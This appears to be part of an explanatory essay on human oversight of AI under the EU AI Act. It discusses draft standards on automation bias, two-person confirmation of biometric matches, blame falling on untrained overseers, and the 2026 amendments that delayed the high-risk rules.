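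The contents list of the draft European standard, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is promising. It has sections on how quickly people need to react, overload, training material and testing for automation bias. Pilots, drivers and radiologists have all had problems in these areas. If the final standard requires providers to test for automation bias with people who resemble the real users, it will fill much of the gap in Article 9.

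The draft will probably do less for employers, since DIN describes it as intended mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its only heading on the competence of overseers concerns people who check biometric identifications, so the retail chain may still have to decide for itself what makes a store manager competent. Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to draw on research about how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

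Haste and secrecy could also weaken the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary rule that lets an AI standard skip its final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation are then held for the next version, so if the oversight draft takes this route, a good objection to its treatment of competence would not affect the first edition. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

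Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published practical recommendations on human oversight for use until the standards are ready. Such guidance is probably more useful to a small employer than a draft standard that costs over €100 to read, but it does not determine what a court or another country's regulator would accept.

### Two people instead of one

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database. Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

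A second check catches fewer mistakes if both reviewers tend to make the same ones, as with the two Patriot batteries. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, both will confirm 9% when their errors are independent, but 19.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, perhaps because both saw the same high confidence score. The European draft standard has a section on keeping reviewers independent, and that independence could matter as much as having two reviewers.

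The requirement that two people check a match does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may sometimes have to act before a second reviewer is available. But a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most. The Act also does not require two people to check a hiring tool.

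### Who takes the blame

The law may also give companies someone convenient to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for a person who is blamed for a failure in an automated system that they had little power to control. In hiring, this could be the store manager. If a rejected applicant complains, the chain can produce a log showing that the manager approved the ranking, even though the manager had 15 minutes and no training.

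Legally, that should not help the chain much. Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, so the manager's lack of training and time would count against the employer. The requirement to give overseers authority and support is also meant to address this problem. In practice, though, the employer writes the job description, controls the training budget and decides whom to discipline. A manager who expects to be blamed for a bad hire may also find it safer to agree with the tool than to overrule it.

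The provider and the employer could also blame each other. The provider could argue that the chain gave the tool to untrained managers, and the chain could answer that the instructions never mentioned store managers. Both might be right, but the dispute would be much easier to settle if the provider's instructions named the intended users and the training they need.

In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, McClune (2026) wants the overseer to have "a real job" and argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save a lot later. That seems right for the chain, since a few hours of practice per manager would cost much less than a discrimination case. But the managers' time comes out of this year's budget, while the savings are uncertain and may take years.

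### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus. It weakened the duty on AI literacy (the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way) and delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Original Act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" among staff, to the best extent possible | Take measures to support its development, with no guaranteed level for any individual |
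| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

The literacy duty covers all AI systems, including the many that are not high-risk. Legislators weakened it because businesses said a strict duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. The old wording was also vague, so the change may make little practical difference, but the old wording did at least make the result of training matter. An employer could now argue that it has complied by offering an online course, without checking whether anybody understood it. Ethiopian Airlines made much the same mistake when it sent its pilots an electronic bulletin about MCAS.

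The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply with the weaker literacy duty, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. Both steps could make the duty more useful. For high-risk systems, Article 26 still requires the deployer to assign competent overseers, so the chain could not use the literacy duty to excuse an untrained store manager.

The amendments give the late standards as one reason for the new dates. This is a fair reason for delay, because providers would otherwise have had to design for requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". For hiring tools that is largely accurate, since Articles 9, 13 and 14 still require much the same of the provider, but from a later date.

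The delay could last much longer for some products. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A ranking tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without the oversight features in Article 14. An employer that buys such a tool in 2029 should ask when the provider first sold that model, because the employer's recruiters may have to make up for the missing features.
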